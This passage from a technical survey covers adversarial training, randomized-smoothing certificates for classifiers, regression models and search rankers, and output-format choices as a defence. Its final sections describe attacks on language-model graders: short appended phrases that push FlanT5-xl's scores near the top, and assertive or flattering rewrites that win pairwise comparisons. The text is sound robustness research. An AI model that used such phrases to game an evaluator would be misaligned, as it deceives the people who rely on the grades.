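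Kira and colleagues applied the same idea to visual place recognition. They combine the model's original training loss on unaltered images, a ranking loss on attacked queries and the FARE penalty, which they call an anchor. The ranking loss requires the attacked query to be closer to the least similar correct image than to any of five wrong ones. Training starts without attacks, and the attack budget then grows over five passes through the data.

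They decided in advance to give up at most 5 points of clean accuracy on validation data. Plain adversarial training, which had no anchor, produced no usable model within that limit. The anchored method raised SuperVLAD's robust accuracy, averaged over budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, from 0% to 47.3% and lowered its clean accuracy by 4.6 points. Plain training achieved higher robust accuracy only when it lowered clean accuracy by 14.3 points. The table gives the percentage of correct top results for SuperVLAD, averaged over four test datasets.

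| Model | Unaltered | Attacked, 2/255 | Attacked, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Plain adversarial training | 61.7 | 46.4 | 32.0 |
| Anchored training | 71.9 | 46.1 | 22.8 |

A ranking loss alone is satisfied by any arrangement of points that puts the correct photograph first, including one that worsens the original model's results elsewhere. The anchor rules out most of these arrangements. It also limits how far the network can adapt, which may be why plain training is more robust at the larger budget.

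The 5-point limit did not hold on the test data. SuperVLAD and BoQ lost only 1.6 to 2.5 points on one set of city photographs, but 17 to 24 points on two datasets where the season or the light differs between query and database. Fine-tuning SuperVLAD on the same pictures without attacks lowered its score by at most 6.5 points, so most of the loss came from the adversarial training. A developer would need to measure the loss on pictures from the place where the system will operate.

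### Text rankers

Adversarial training is harder for text, because finding the inner maximum requires a search over words. Some attacks on text search systems try thousands of versions of one document, which is far too slow to repeat for every training example. A developer can prepare altered documents in advance, but those documents will have been designed to fool an earlier version of the model. Moving the word vectors with PGD is faster, but the moved vectors may not correspond to any real text.

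Yu-An Liu and colleagues proposed perturbation-invariant adversarial training for neural text rankers. It splits the loss into two terms, much as TRADES does. One term rewards a correct ranking of the unaltered documents, and the other penalises differences between the model's outputs for the original and altered documents. Suppose a relevant page scores 2.0 and a spam page 1.5, and an edit raises the spam page to 1.9. The order is unchanged, but the second term still penalises the rise, so the model can learn from attacks that don't change the ranking.

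This penalty is right only if the edit leaves the page's relevance unchanged, as replacing a word with a synonym usually does. A ranker trained to ignore all added sentences would resist the empty sentences that CRAFT adds, but it would also undervalue sentences that improve the page. Nguyen and Raff could use the nearest training example to estimate how much change to allow. A text ranker would need a similar estimate of how much each edit changes a page's relevance, which probably requires human judgments of the altered pages.

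## Certified guarantees for labels, numbers and rankings

Adversarial training makes a model harder to attack, but testing it can only show that particular attacks failed. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a given size, called the certified radius, changes the output by more than a stated amount. Some methods obtain the proof by tracing every possible perturbation through the network layer by layer, which is costly and restricts the choice of network. Randomized smoothing needs only the model's outputs on noisy copies of the input, so it works with any model. (Certificates against poisoned training data rest on different methods.)

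### A vote over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the input. They run an ordinary classifier on many such copies and output the most common label. If the winning label gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up gets p_B, the winner stays the same for every perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

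R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

With two classes, the proof is short. The noisy copies of an input form a cloud around it, and an attack shifts the whole cloud by δ. The defender knows that 90% of the original cloud gets label A, but not where the boundary of A lies. The worst case is a flat boundary at right angles to δ, because the cloud then moves straight towards it. The share of votes for A falls to

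Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

A perturbation of size 0.5 lowers the vote share from 0.90 to 0.61, and one of size 0.64 lowers it to 0.50. Since a classifier with such a boundary could exist, nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

For a linear model, the certificate is exact. The spam filter with weights (3, 4) and a threshold of 4 gives one message a score of 5, which puts it 0.2 from the boundary. Noise with σ = 0.5 changes the score by a standard deviation of 2.5, so the margin of 1 is 0.4 standard deviations and 65.5% of the noisy copies are labelled "spam". The formula gives a certified radius of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which equals the distance to the boundary.

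More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture. The table gives Cohen and colleagues' 2019 results on ImageNet, using the best of their noise levels for each radius. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and certifies at that radius.

| Radius (ℓ2) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
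| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

The defender can only estimate the vote shares, so must use a cautious lower bound for p_A. Suppose the defender accepts a 0.1% chance of error and sets p_B to its largest possible value, 1 − p_A. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, the defender can conclude only that p_A is at least 0.933, which limits the radius to 0.75 at σ = 0.5. If 100,000 copies all agree, the limit rises to 1.9.

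### Top-k lists and sets of labels

Cohen and colleagues cite a more general rule, which Levine and colleagues and Salman and colleagues published in 2019. If a function takes values between 0 and 1, and h is its average over the noisy copies, then a perturbation of ℓ2 size r changes Φ⁻¹(h) by at most r/σ. The rule applies to vote shares because they are averages of this kind. In the label certificate, Φ⁻¹(p_A) can fall by up to r/σ while Φ⁻¹(p_B) rises by up to the same amount, so the formula divides by two.

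The same rule gives a simple certificate for top-k outputs. For a label to leave the top k, k rivals have to overtake it. It therefore stays in as long as it remains ahead of the rival with the k-th highest share, p_(k), which holds up to

R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_(k))).

Suppose "dog" gets 40% of the votes, "wolf" 35% and "fox" 10%, with the rest spread over other labels. At σ = 0.5, "dog" is guaranteed to stay first within a radius of 0.03 and in the top two within 0.26. These bounds are conservative because they allow for every label reaching its worst case at once, even though the shares must add up to 1.

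A smoothed multi-label classifier reports every label predicted for more than half of the copies. If a label's share is p, whether it is reported cannot change within a radius of σ·|Φ⁻¹(p)|. If "person" gets 95%, "dog" 80% and "sofa" 45%, the radii at σ = 0.5 are 0.82, 0.42 and 0.06. The full set of labels is guaranteed to stay the same only within the smallest radius, so one label with a share near 50% can leave the whole output with almost no guarantee. Reporting a separate radius for each label avoids this. For example, a system that hides pictures labelled "advertisement" needs a guarantee only for that label.

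### A range for a number

A regression model's output changes under almost any perturbation, so its certificate has to be a range. Averaging the predictions over noisy copies of the input gives a loose range. Suppose a house-price model can return anything from £0 to £2 million and its average over the noisy copies is £500,000. With σ = 0.5 and an attack of size 0.25, the general rule guarantees only that the average under attack lies between £240,000 and £861,000. If prices have no upper limit, the rule guarantees nothing, because a few enormous predictions can change the average by any amount.

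The median is less sensitive to extreme predictions than the mean, and Chiang and colleagues used it in 2020 to certify models that locate objects in pictures. The share of noisy estimates below a given price is an average of zeros and ones, so the rule applies to it. At the price where this share is 30.9%, Φ⁻¹(0.309) is −0.5. The attack can raise this value by at most 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, to zero, which corresponds to a share of one half. The attack therefore cannot push the median below that price. The same argument in the other direction gives an upper limit, so the median stays between the 30.9th and 69.1st percentiles of the original noisy estimates.

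The width of this range in pounds depends on the model. If the noisy estimates are normally distributed around £500,000 with a standard deviation of £40,000, the range runs from £480,000 to £520,000, and a defender with a tolerance of £20,000 can certify a radius of 0.25. A standard deviation ten times as large would make the range ten times as wide.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* (Miri Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, 2024) uses a compromise between the average and the median. The method sorts the n noisy predictions, drops a share α from each end and averages the rest. The user sets a range of acceptable values, and the trimmed average always lies inside it if at most αn predictions lie outside. With 50 predictions that each have a 90% chance of being acceptable, the chance of an acceptable result is 0.5% without trimming, 94% with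 α = 0.15 and 99% with α = 0.2.

The certificate works backwards from there. Suppose 97% of the predictions for the unaltered input are acceptable and the user wants a 99% chance of an acceptable result. With α = 0.2, the share can drop to 90%, which gives a radius of

σ · (Φ⁻¹(0.97) − Φ⁻¹(0.90)) = 0.5 × (1.88 − 1.28) = 0.30.

A single noisy prediction would get no certificate, since its 97% is already below the target. With a single noisy prediction and a target of only 50%, the formula becomes σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). Miri Rekavandi and colleagues point out that this is the radius of a two-class classifier with the labels "acceptable" and "not acceptable".

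### Using the variance and the slope

In *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, Zhang and Frank (2026) object that α-smoothing only records whether each prediction is acceptable, which discards information about how the predictions vary. They also note that it defines the acceptable range around the original model's prediction, although the user receives the smoothed one. Their own certificate bounds how far the smoothed prediction can move from its value on the unaltered input.

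The simplest version uses only the variance C of the noisy predictions:

1. Let w be the ratio between the probability density of a noisy copy in the shifted cloud and its density in the original cloud. The change in the average prediction equals the average of (f − g)·(w − 1) over the original cloud, where f is the prediction for one copy.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √C times the standard deviation of w.
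3. For normal noise and a perturbation of size R, the variance of w is e^(R²/σ²) − 1.
4. Setting √C · √(e^(R²/σ²) − 1) equal to the tolerance t and solving for R gives

R = σ · √log(1 + t²/C).

Zhang and Frank write ε for the tolerance. With σ = 0.5, t = 1 and C = 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × √log 3 ≈ 0.52.

The second version also uses G, the length of the gradient of the smoothed prediction. A straight slope of G accounts for a variance of σ²G² and can move the prediction by at most R·G. Only the remaining variance can hide a sharper change, so the largest possible shift is

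√(C − σ²G²) · √(e^(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²) + R·G.

If G is 0.6, this reaches the tolerance of 1 at R = 0.55, slightly above the earlier 0.52. Because C is fixed, a steeper slope does not always mean a smaller radius. The radius falls from 0.61 at a slope of zero to 0.52 at about 1.05, then rises to 0.71 at 1.41, where the slope accounts for all the variance and the model behaves like a linear one.

Zhang and Frank tested their certificates on a network that estimates how far a handwritten digit has been rotated, with a tolerance of 10 degrees. Because angles have a limited range, these versions of the certificates also use the mean prediction and the bounds on the output. The table gives results for 100 test pictures, with the best noise level for each method. The last three columns give the share of pictures for which the estimate was within 10 degrees of the truth and the certified radius was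 at least the stated value.

| Certificate | σ | Mean radius | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance | 0.06 | 0.090 | 57% | 2% | 1% |
| α-smoothing | 0.06 | 0.120 | 65% | 39% | 7% |
| Mean, variance and gradient | 0.75 | 0.210 | 95% | 95% | 54% |

The gradient makes much more difference here than in the worked example, partly because it makes stronger noise useful, whereas α-smoothing certified nothing at σ = 0.5 or above. The radii are still small. A perturbation of size 0.21, spread evenly over the picture's 784 pixels, changes each pixel by less than 1% of the brightness range.

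The proof also assumes that the defender knows the variance and the gradient, but in practice both are estimated from samples. Zhang and Frank use confidence intervals that are accurate only for large samples. When they attacked the network with PGD at σ = 0.5, the smallest harmful perturbation PGD found was on average 3.4 times the certified radius. For two of the 100 pictures, however, PGD found a harmful perturbation inside the certified radius, which they attribute to sampling error. A defender who needs a strict guarantee would have to use wider intervals, which give smaller certified radii.

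In a second test, on a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, the gradient certificate reached a mean radius of 2.15 with a tolerance of six years, compared with 0.82 for α-smoothing. Both methods used noise with σ = 0.75 on pixels between 0 and 1, and the network had no extra training on noisy pictures. Noise that strong hides much of a face. A network that estimated nearly the same age for every noisy picture would have a large radius but be useless, so the radius means little without the smoothed model's error on unaltered inputs.

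### Smoothing a driving model

Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues measured that error directly in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026). For each of two models that predict vehicle movement, they averaged the predictions from 20 noisy versions of a car's past path. They computed no certificates, so their results show how smoothing performs against one kind of attack but guarantee nothing about others.

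The experiments used two kinds of noise. Position noise moves the recorded points at random, which can produce paths that no car could drive. Control noise changes the car's control inputs, such as its acceleration, and recomputes the path. The table gives the average distance in metres between the predicted and true paths for the model Trajectron++ at German roundabouts, with σ = 0.25 metres. The column headings give the attacker's limit on changes to the past path.

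| Smoothing | No attack | 0.25 m | 0.5 m | 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 4.99 | 5.56 | 6.34 |
| Position noise | 0.34 | 1.41 | 1.61 | 2.71 |
| Control noise | 0.53 | 2.82 | 3.03 | 4.88 |
| Control noise, also in training | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 1.10 |

Smoothing cut the error under attack by up to 90%, but in these rows it also multiplied the error without an attack by about three to five. The best smoothed version of Trajectron++ in any of the roundabout tests still had an error of 0.30 metres on unaltered paths, more than twice the original. Schumann and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as marginal at most, which fits the other model, ADAPT, much better. At the same roundabouts, control noise without retraining lowered ADAPT's error on unaltered paths from 0.54 to 0.49 metres. But with σ = 1 metre, control noise without retraining raised the error of Trajectron++ under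 the weakest attack from 4.99 to 10.60 metres.

### Keeping documents out of the top K

For image search, the general rule gives a certificate whenever the scores lie between 0 and 1 and the engine averages them over noisy pictures. Suppose a product has an average score of 0.6, the rival above it has 0.8, and σ = 0.5. In a candidate attack, only the product's score can change, and it stays below the rival's within a radius of 0.5 × (0.84 − 0.25) = 0.29. In a query attack, the rival's score can fall at the same time, so the radius is half as large.

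*Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines certified top-K robustness as a guarantee that no document ranked below place K can enter the top K through any change the attacker is allowed to make. The paper's method, CertDR, defends against synonym swaps such as those of PRADA. Because text needs a different kind of noise, CertDR makes many copies of each document and replaces every word with a random choice from a list of close synonyms. It then scores the copies and ranks the documents by average score.

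The proof compares the lists of an original word and its replacement. Suppose each list has ten words and they share nine. If the attacker replaces three words, there is a 0.9³ = 0.73 probability that a random copy of the altered document could also have come from the original. Those copies contribute equally to the average scores of both documents. The other 27% could at worst go from a score of 0 to 1, so the document's average score rises by at most 0.27. CertDR certifies a query if the Kth-ranked document leads the next one by more than the largest such rise among the lower-ranked documents.

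This test is demanding because the attacker may replace every word. In a passage of 58 words, even lists that overlap by 99% allow a rise of 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Smoothing also worsened the search results, which Wu and colleagues measured with MRR@10. This metric averages 1/rank of the first relevant result, counting zero if there is none in the top ten. For long documents, MRR@10 fell from 0.443 to 0.364, or to 0.226 when they did not train the ranker on documents with random synonyms.

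### Hiding words at random

In *RobustMask*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that a defender rarely knows which synonyms an attacker will use. Their method hides a random share of the words and allows for an attacker who replaces a limited number of words with any others. If a mask hides all the altered words, the masked versions of the original and altered texts are identical.

Suppose an attacker alters three words in a 50-word text. Hiding 60% of the words covers all three in 21% of the masked copies, while hiding 90% covers them in 72%. A language model such as BERT can still make some sense of masked text because it learned to fill in hidden words during training. RobustMask trains it further to choose which of two masked documents is more relevant to a query. It then takes a vote across many masked copies on whether the document in place K should stay ahead of the next one, which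 turns the ranking problem into a two-class vote.

Liu and colleagues report that RobustMask certified 58% of queries at the top ten, compared with 9.5% for CertDR, and cut PRADA's success rate from 57.4% to 16.7%. The PRADA rates differ in their detailed results for one set of queries, where the attack succeeded 78.6% of the time against an undefended BERT ranker and 23.8% to 38.1% against RobustMask, depending on the share of words hidden. Stuffing the document with query words succeeded 92.9% of the time without a defence, 64.3% with 30% of the words hidden and 11.9% with 90% hidden.

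RobustMask reduced search quality only slightly. On MS MARCO passages, RobustMask lowered MRR@10 from 34.3 to 34.1 (on a scale of 100) with 60% of the words hidden, while CertDR lowered it to 31.9. On the smaller set of queries from 2019, RobustMask lowered MRR@10 from 85.7 to 83.6, and CertDR lowered it to 77.4.

The certified 58% is harder to accept because the published proof contains an error. The proof limits the rise in score to α·β·Δ, where Δ is the chance that a mask leaves an altered word visible, α is the probability of any one mask, and β is an average score. Δ is already a sum of mask probabilities, so multiplying by α counts them twice. For example, if a text has two words, one hidden at random, a model could score 1 when the altered word is visible and 0 otherwise. Altering one word would then raise the average score by 1/2, but the formula allows at most 1/2 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/4.

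A correct limit would be Δ, unless the defender can prove that β is below 1 for every possible replacement. RobustMask only estimates β from samples. According to the paper, the method can certify some documents against changes to 30% of their words. For a 58-word passage with six words left visible, Δ would then be about 0.89, so a valid certificate would need a very large lead. The drop in PRADA's success does not depend on the proof, so it is still good evidence that masking helps. The 58% figure should not count as a proved guarantee. Even a correct figure would not be directly comparable with CertDR's, because the two methods allow the attacker different changes.

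### Ranking attacks outside the guarantees

Both methods protect the top K from altered versions of documents already on the list. Neither covers changes to the query or new documents, such as passages that attackers insert to match many queries. Their proofs also assume that the text keeps its length, so they do not directly cover attacks that add sentences, as CRAFT does. A top-ten guarantee does not cover the order within the top ten, so an attacker can still move a page from tenth place to first.

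CertDR also covers attacks that alter several lower-ranked documents at once. It scores each document separately, so if none of them can overtake the document in place K when altered alone, altering the others as well won't help any of them do so. This reasoning would not apply to a listwise model, which scores the documents together.

A further problem is that the certificate covers only pages ranked below the top K. Sellers edit pages before the search engine ranks them, so an altered page may already be in the top K when the engine computes the certificate. The engine would also need to check that each page in the top K would have ranked there without whatever permitted edit its seller may have made. CertDR's argument about overlapping lists could provide this check, since it limits how much an edit has already raised a page's score as well as how much one could raise it.

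### What certificates are worth in practice

The strongest criticism comes from Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*. They point out that a certificate gives the distance to the nearest input with a different label, whether or not the current label is right, so an attacked picture can have a certificate too. A classifier that gives every input the same label with a vote share of 75% would certify every input but be useless. They fear that the word "guarantee" will lead companies to neglect other protections, and warn that attackers who can see the certificates may use them to find adversarial examples.

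*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes a use that answers part of this criticism. The defender computes the certificate for the input as received. If the attacker's budget is no larger than the certified radius, the unaltered input lies within that radius, so the model must give it the same label. The label may still be wrong, but the attack did not cause the mistake. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds in this case, so the dispute is mainly about whether real attackers stay within the radius.

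Attackers often do not have to stay within the norm limit that a certificate covers. Rotating a picture, for example, can produce a large ℓ2 change while looking harmless. Certificates for one norm also translate badly into others. For a 224 by 224 colour picture, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers an attack that changes every colour value by the same amount only if that amount is below about a third of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of up to about 12. Cullen and colleagues call for certificates designed around the attacks that a particular system faces, such as certificates based on edit distance for text. They also warn that the false sense of security from a partial guarantee could outweigh its benefit. That risk depends on how developers present the result. Saying that a predicted price cannot move by more than £20,000 under a specified change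 to the input is useful and hard to misread, while calling the model "certified robust" could make users think it is safer than it is.

Of the objections to randomized smoothing, researchers have made the clearest progress on the amount of computation it needs. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) notes that defenders usually run the model 100,000 times per input, even when ten runs would show that certification is hopeless. Checking after every run and stopping when the result looks favorable would raise the chance of a false certificate. One of Voráček's methods therefore checks only when the number of runs reaches a power of two, and gives successive checks 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on of the permitted chance of a false certificate. These shares add up to 1, so the defender can stop early without weakening the guarantee.

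Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the number of model runs further by weakening the guarantee. They run the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled inputs, then look for a faster test that rarely passes inputs that failed the certificate. The test adds noise to a new input once and passes the label if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. This takes one run of the model, plus 50 to choose the label by vote, instead of 2,000. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet with σ = 0.5 for ResNet-50 and for a vision transformer that receives the images after another network has denoised them.

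| Radius | ResNet-50, full | ResNet-50, cheap | Transformer, full | Transformer, cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 53.6% | 41.7% | 55.2% | 47.0% |
| 0.50 | 47.6% | 28.0% | 51.6% | 34.0% |
| 0.75 | 41.1% | none | 48.2% | none |

The low-compute test fails at larger radii because it has to allow for the attacker. To keep false approvals under attack below 5%, the test may wrongly approve only 0.4% of unaltered inputs at a radius of 0.5, and 0.08% at 0.75. The calculation always adds one imaginary error for caution. With 500 inputs, that error amounts to 0.2%, which exceeds the limit at 0.75 and is presumably why the table has no result there. Much heavier sampling during this preparation gave the transformer some certificates at that radius.

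Defenders can also run the faster test first and compute the full certificate only for inputs it rejects. At a radius of 0.14, this approach averaged 829 runs on ResNet-50. Networks built for layer-by-layer proofs need one run and give a guarantee for every input. However, the best one in the comparison had a certified accuracy of 41.2% at that radius, compared with 56.1% for full smoothing.

The 5% limit on false approvals applies to the average over future inputs and assumes that the unaltered ones resemble those used to set the threshold. The rate can be higher for a rare class or an unusual kind of picture. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest uses such as auditing large datasets, where occasional errors are tolerable. The method is less well suited to a system that guards against a determined attacker, who can choose to alter the inputs on which the low-compute test is least reliable.

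## Whether changing the output format reduces the risk

A designer can often change a model's output format and still answer the same question. A valuation website could show a price band instead of an exact price, and an automatic essay grader could pick the better of two essays instead of scoring each one. If attacks on one format succeed less often, switching to it seems like an easy defence.

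### Sorting a price into bands

The linear house-price model with weights (3, 4) gives one house a score of 5, or £500,000. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 can move that score by up to 0.7 either way. Suppose the website sorts scores into bands and shows the midpoint of the band. The table compares bands of width 1 (£100,000) and width 4 (£400,000), with two edge placements for each width. A score exactly on an edge belongs to the band above.

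| Band containing the score | Price shown | Prices the attacker can produce | Budget needed to change the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bands | £500,000 | Anything from £430,000 to £570,000 | Any above zero |
| 4.5 to 5.5 | £500,000 | £400,000 or £600,000 | About 0.071 |
| 5 to 6 | £550,000 | £450,000 | Any above zero |
| 3 to 7 | £500,000 | None | About 0.286 |
| 5 to 9 | £700,000 | £300,000 | Any above zero |

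An attacker can't move the score of a house in the middle of a wide band far enough to change its displayed price. But when the house is at the edge of a wide band, a tiny perturbation lowers the displayed price by £400,000, nearly six times the most an attacker could take off without bands. The score itself moves by the same 0.7 in every row.

These gains and losses cancel out on average. If the model's estimates fall evenly across the bands, an attacker who wants higher prices can push 70% of houses up a £100,000 band, or 17.5% of them up a £400,000 band. Either way, the average gain is £70,000 per house, the same as with no bands. If harm grows with the square of the change, the £400,000 bands make the average harm almost six times as large as with no bands. The £400,000 bands also make the website less accurate even without an attack, since the midpoint of a band is £100,000 from the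 model's estimate on average.

Bands do make one useful check possible. If an attack pushes a score into another band, the score must still lie within 0.7 (£70,000) of the edge it crossed, so the website could send every score that close to an edge to a human valuer. This would flag 35% of ordinary houses with £400,000 bands and all of them with £100,000 bands.

### What a lower success rate can mean

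Suppose a tester counts any change of more than £20,000 in the displayed price as a successful attack. When the model's prices are shown without bands, the attack succeeds on every house. When the same model's prices are shown in £400,000 bands, it succeeds on 35% of houses, if the attacker can push each price in whichever direction is easier.

The success rate drops because the measure of damage is coarser and ignores any movement inside a band. Changing the format can also lower the success rate of an attacker who has to search by sending queries, because a band reveals less than an exact price and the search takes longer. If the designer trains a new model to predict bands directly, that model may itself be less sensitive to the perturbation, or more sensitive.

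A tester can separate the effect of output format on a model's sensitivity to attack from the effects of hiding information and measuring changes more coarsely. Giving the attacker the model's gradients in both formats prevents either format from gaining an advantage by hiding information. Recording changes in the underlying scores, as well as in the final output, reveals shifts that the coarser measure misses. Any remaining difference between the formats is a difference in sensitivity, which matters most against attacks prepared on a surrogate model.

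### Turning a number into a vote

Predicting a number and predicting a label are provably equivalent for one kind of guarantee, certified robustness to poisoned training data. In *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) protect a regression model by splitting the training data among several models and reporting the median of their predictions. A fixed rule assigns each training record to one model, so adding or deleting a record can corrupt only that model.

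In their example, five models predict 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the user wants the median to stay at or below 5.4. Four predictions are below the bound, and the median stays there as long as three of them do. An attacker can therefore corrupt any one model without breaking the guarantee. If 2 becomes 1,000, the median rises only from 4 to 5, while the average rises from 4 to 203.6. Corrupting a second model could push the median over the bound. In general, with T models (an odd number) and n predictions at or below the bound, the guarantee survives

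R = n − (T + 1)/2

corrupted models, here 4 − 3 = 1. If all five predictions had started below the bound, R would be 2, so the median would hold as long as fewer than half the models were corrupted.

If each prediction becomes a vote on whether the price is at most 5.4, the result is four votes to one, and the attacker can again change one vote without changing the majority. Hammoudeh and Lowd prove that the two versions always have the same R. This lets them reuse existing guarantees for classifiers, but it also means that the yes-or-no format adds no protection. The protection comes from splitting the data and taking the median. A yes-or-no output would not protect a single least-squares line fitted to all the records, because one false record could still move the line's prediction across the bound.

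The guarantee also depends on the bound the user picks. With a bound of 4.5 in the same example, R is zero.

The method splits the training data among several models, which can reduce accuracy because each model learns from less data. In tests on six datasets, the finest split lowered the best certified accuracy by up to 28%. On about 2,600 house sales in Ames, Iowa, one variant, which lets the models share some data, guaranteed that half of its predictions would stay within 15% of the true price if an attacker corrupted up to 1% of the training records. Its guarantee covers deleted records but not added ones. Another variant, which takes the median price of the most similar houses, covered both kinds of change and guaranteed 30% of its predictions with up to 4% of the records corrupted.

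### One watermark detector in three formats

Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark*, compared three output formats for watermark detection. Some image generators hide a string of bits in every picture they produce so that a detector can later recognise it as AI-generated. Here the string had 30 bits, and the detector flagged a picture if at least 25 of the decoded bits (83%) were correct. An attacker might perturb a picture to remove the watermark or to forge one.

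Jiang and colleagues applied randomized smoothing to the same decoder in three ways, using 10,000 noisy copies of each picture with σ = 0.1:

- **Multi-class:** The copies vote on each bit separately, and the detector counts how many of the winning bits are correct.
- **Multi-label:** The positions of the 1s in the string are treated as a set of labels, and the guarantee limits how many of them an attack can change.
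- **Regression:** The detector computes the share of correct bits in each copy and takes the median share.

All three versions end in the same yes-or-no decision. On pictures from Stable Diffusion, the regression version had the lowest certified error rates, meaning the share of pictures for which the proof could not rule out a wrong decision. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the regression version taking more account of the relations between bits.

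Suppose, as an extreme case, that every noisy copy has exactly four wrong bits, but a different four each time, so that each bit is right in 87% of copies. The multi-class certificate protects each bit up to a radius of about 0.11. Beyond that, it cannot rule out all 30 bits flipping at once. The regression certificate uses the number of correct bits, which is 26 in every copy, and with 10,000 copies it can guarantee that the picture stays above the threshold up to a radius of about 0.32.

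This is evidence that the regression format allows a stronger proof, but it doesn't show that the detector is harder to fool, because the multi-class and multi-label detectors may withstand attacks that their certificates can't rule out. Jiang and colleagues ran real attacks on the regression version and the unsmoothed detector, but not on the other two. Heavy JPEG compression made the unsmoothed detector miss up to 25% of watermarked pictures, while the smoothed regression version missed almost none.

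The lesson for designers is to apply the threshold as late as possible, which fits Zhang and Frank's objection to α-smoothing. Hammoudeh and Lowd lose nothing by turning predictions into votes because, for a fixed bound, all that matters is which side of it each prediction is on. The multi-class watermark detector does lose something because it turns each bit into a separate vote before counting how many are correct.

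### Scoring a text or comparing two

Developers use language models to grade summaries, essays and other models' answers. Like re-rankers, these graders can be pointwise or pairwise. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) describes pointwise graders, which give each text a score, for example from 1 to 5, and pairwise graders, which compare two texts and report a win, a tie or a loss.

In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) tested whether adding a short fixed phrase to the end of any text could raise its grade. They used 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each, and 60 conversations with six possible replies each. For each format, they searched for phrases of up to four words that worked on FlanT5-xl, a 3-billion-parameter model. They then added the phrase to one text at a time and left the competing texts unchanged.

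The phrase for overall summary quality raised the average absolute score from 3.73 to 4.74 out of 5, and the average probability of winning in the comparative format from 50% to 51.3%. Because these scales differ, the researchers also converted both results to ranks, where 1 is best.

| What the model graded | Average rank, no attack | Absolute scoring, attacked | Comparison, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
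| Summaries, overall quality | 8.50 | 1.03 | 7.96 |
| Summaries, factual consistency | 8.50 | 1.71 | 6.32 |
| Replies, overall quality | 3.50 | 1.07 | 3.16 |

The attacker could use the model's output probabilities in both formats, so hidden information doesn't explain this gap. A coarse measure doesn't explain it either, because both formats produced finely graded scores that rarely tied.

But the rank depends on how close the rivals' scores are. Before the attack, the 16 summarisation systems had average absolute scores between 3.61 and 3.79, so a rise of one point was enough to pass nearly all of them. The absolute grader was also much less accurate on summaries, with a correlation with human ratings of overall quality of 0.25, against 0.55 for the comparative grader. When a grader barely separates good summaries from bad ones, it is easy to push a system up the ranking. On the replies,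 though, the two formats were about equally accurate (0.36 and 0.39), and the gap in robustness was still large. Comparison seems to have been less sensitive for this model and this kind of attack.

Raina and colleagues tested one possible reason their comparative grader was harder to attack. The grader reads each pair in both orders, so a phrase has to work whether its text comes first or second. When they fixed the order and searched for phrases again, the attacks improved only slightly, so most of the difference remains unexplained. They suggest that attacks may also be harder because the phrase has to work against any text it might be compared with.

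Absolute scoring was also more vulnerable on some models than on others. The attack phrase for overall summary quality raised the average rank to 2.30 on Llama-2, but it lowered the texts' ranks on Mistral and GPT-3.5. The researchers did not test pairwise comparison on GPT-3.5 because of the cost. Ranking 16 summaries takes 240 comparisons when each pair is compared in both orders, but only 16 absolute scores.

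### Later studies with the opposite result

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* that pairwise comparison was easier to manipulate than absolute scoring. They recorded which of two answers a model preferred, then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its facts. Across four Llama and Qwen models, the rewritten answer won about 35% of comparisons. When the models gave absolute scores from 1 to 7 instead, it overtook the other answer in about 9% of cases.

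Part of this difference may arise because absolute scores are coarser than comparisons. On a separate set of answers of equal quality, absolute scores tied 85% to 93% of the time and comparisons 2% to 7%. Suppose two answers deserve 5.2 and 4.8, and a confident tone adds 0.5 to the weaker one. The comparison can flip, but both answers still score 5 when rounded to whole numbers. The reported method averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, which would seldom produce exact ties, so the researchers presumably rounded the averages before counting ties.

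Another of their experiments is harder to explain this way. The models judged two answers, one that followed every formatting instruction and one that broke some of them. Making the worse answer more assertive sharply reduced the accuracy of comparisons, especially when it had broken only one or two instructions, but hardly affected absolute scoring. A tie would not have counted as correct here, so the absolute graders must still have told the answers apart. This suggests that comparisons really are more sensitive to tone than absolute scoring.

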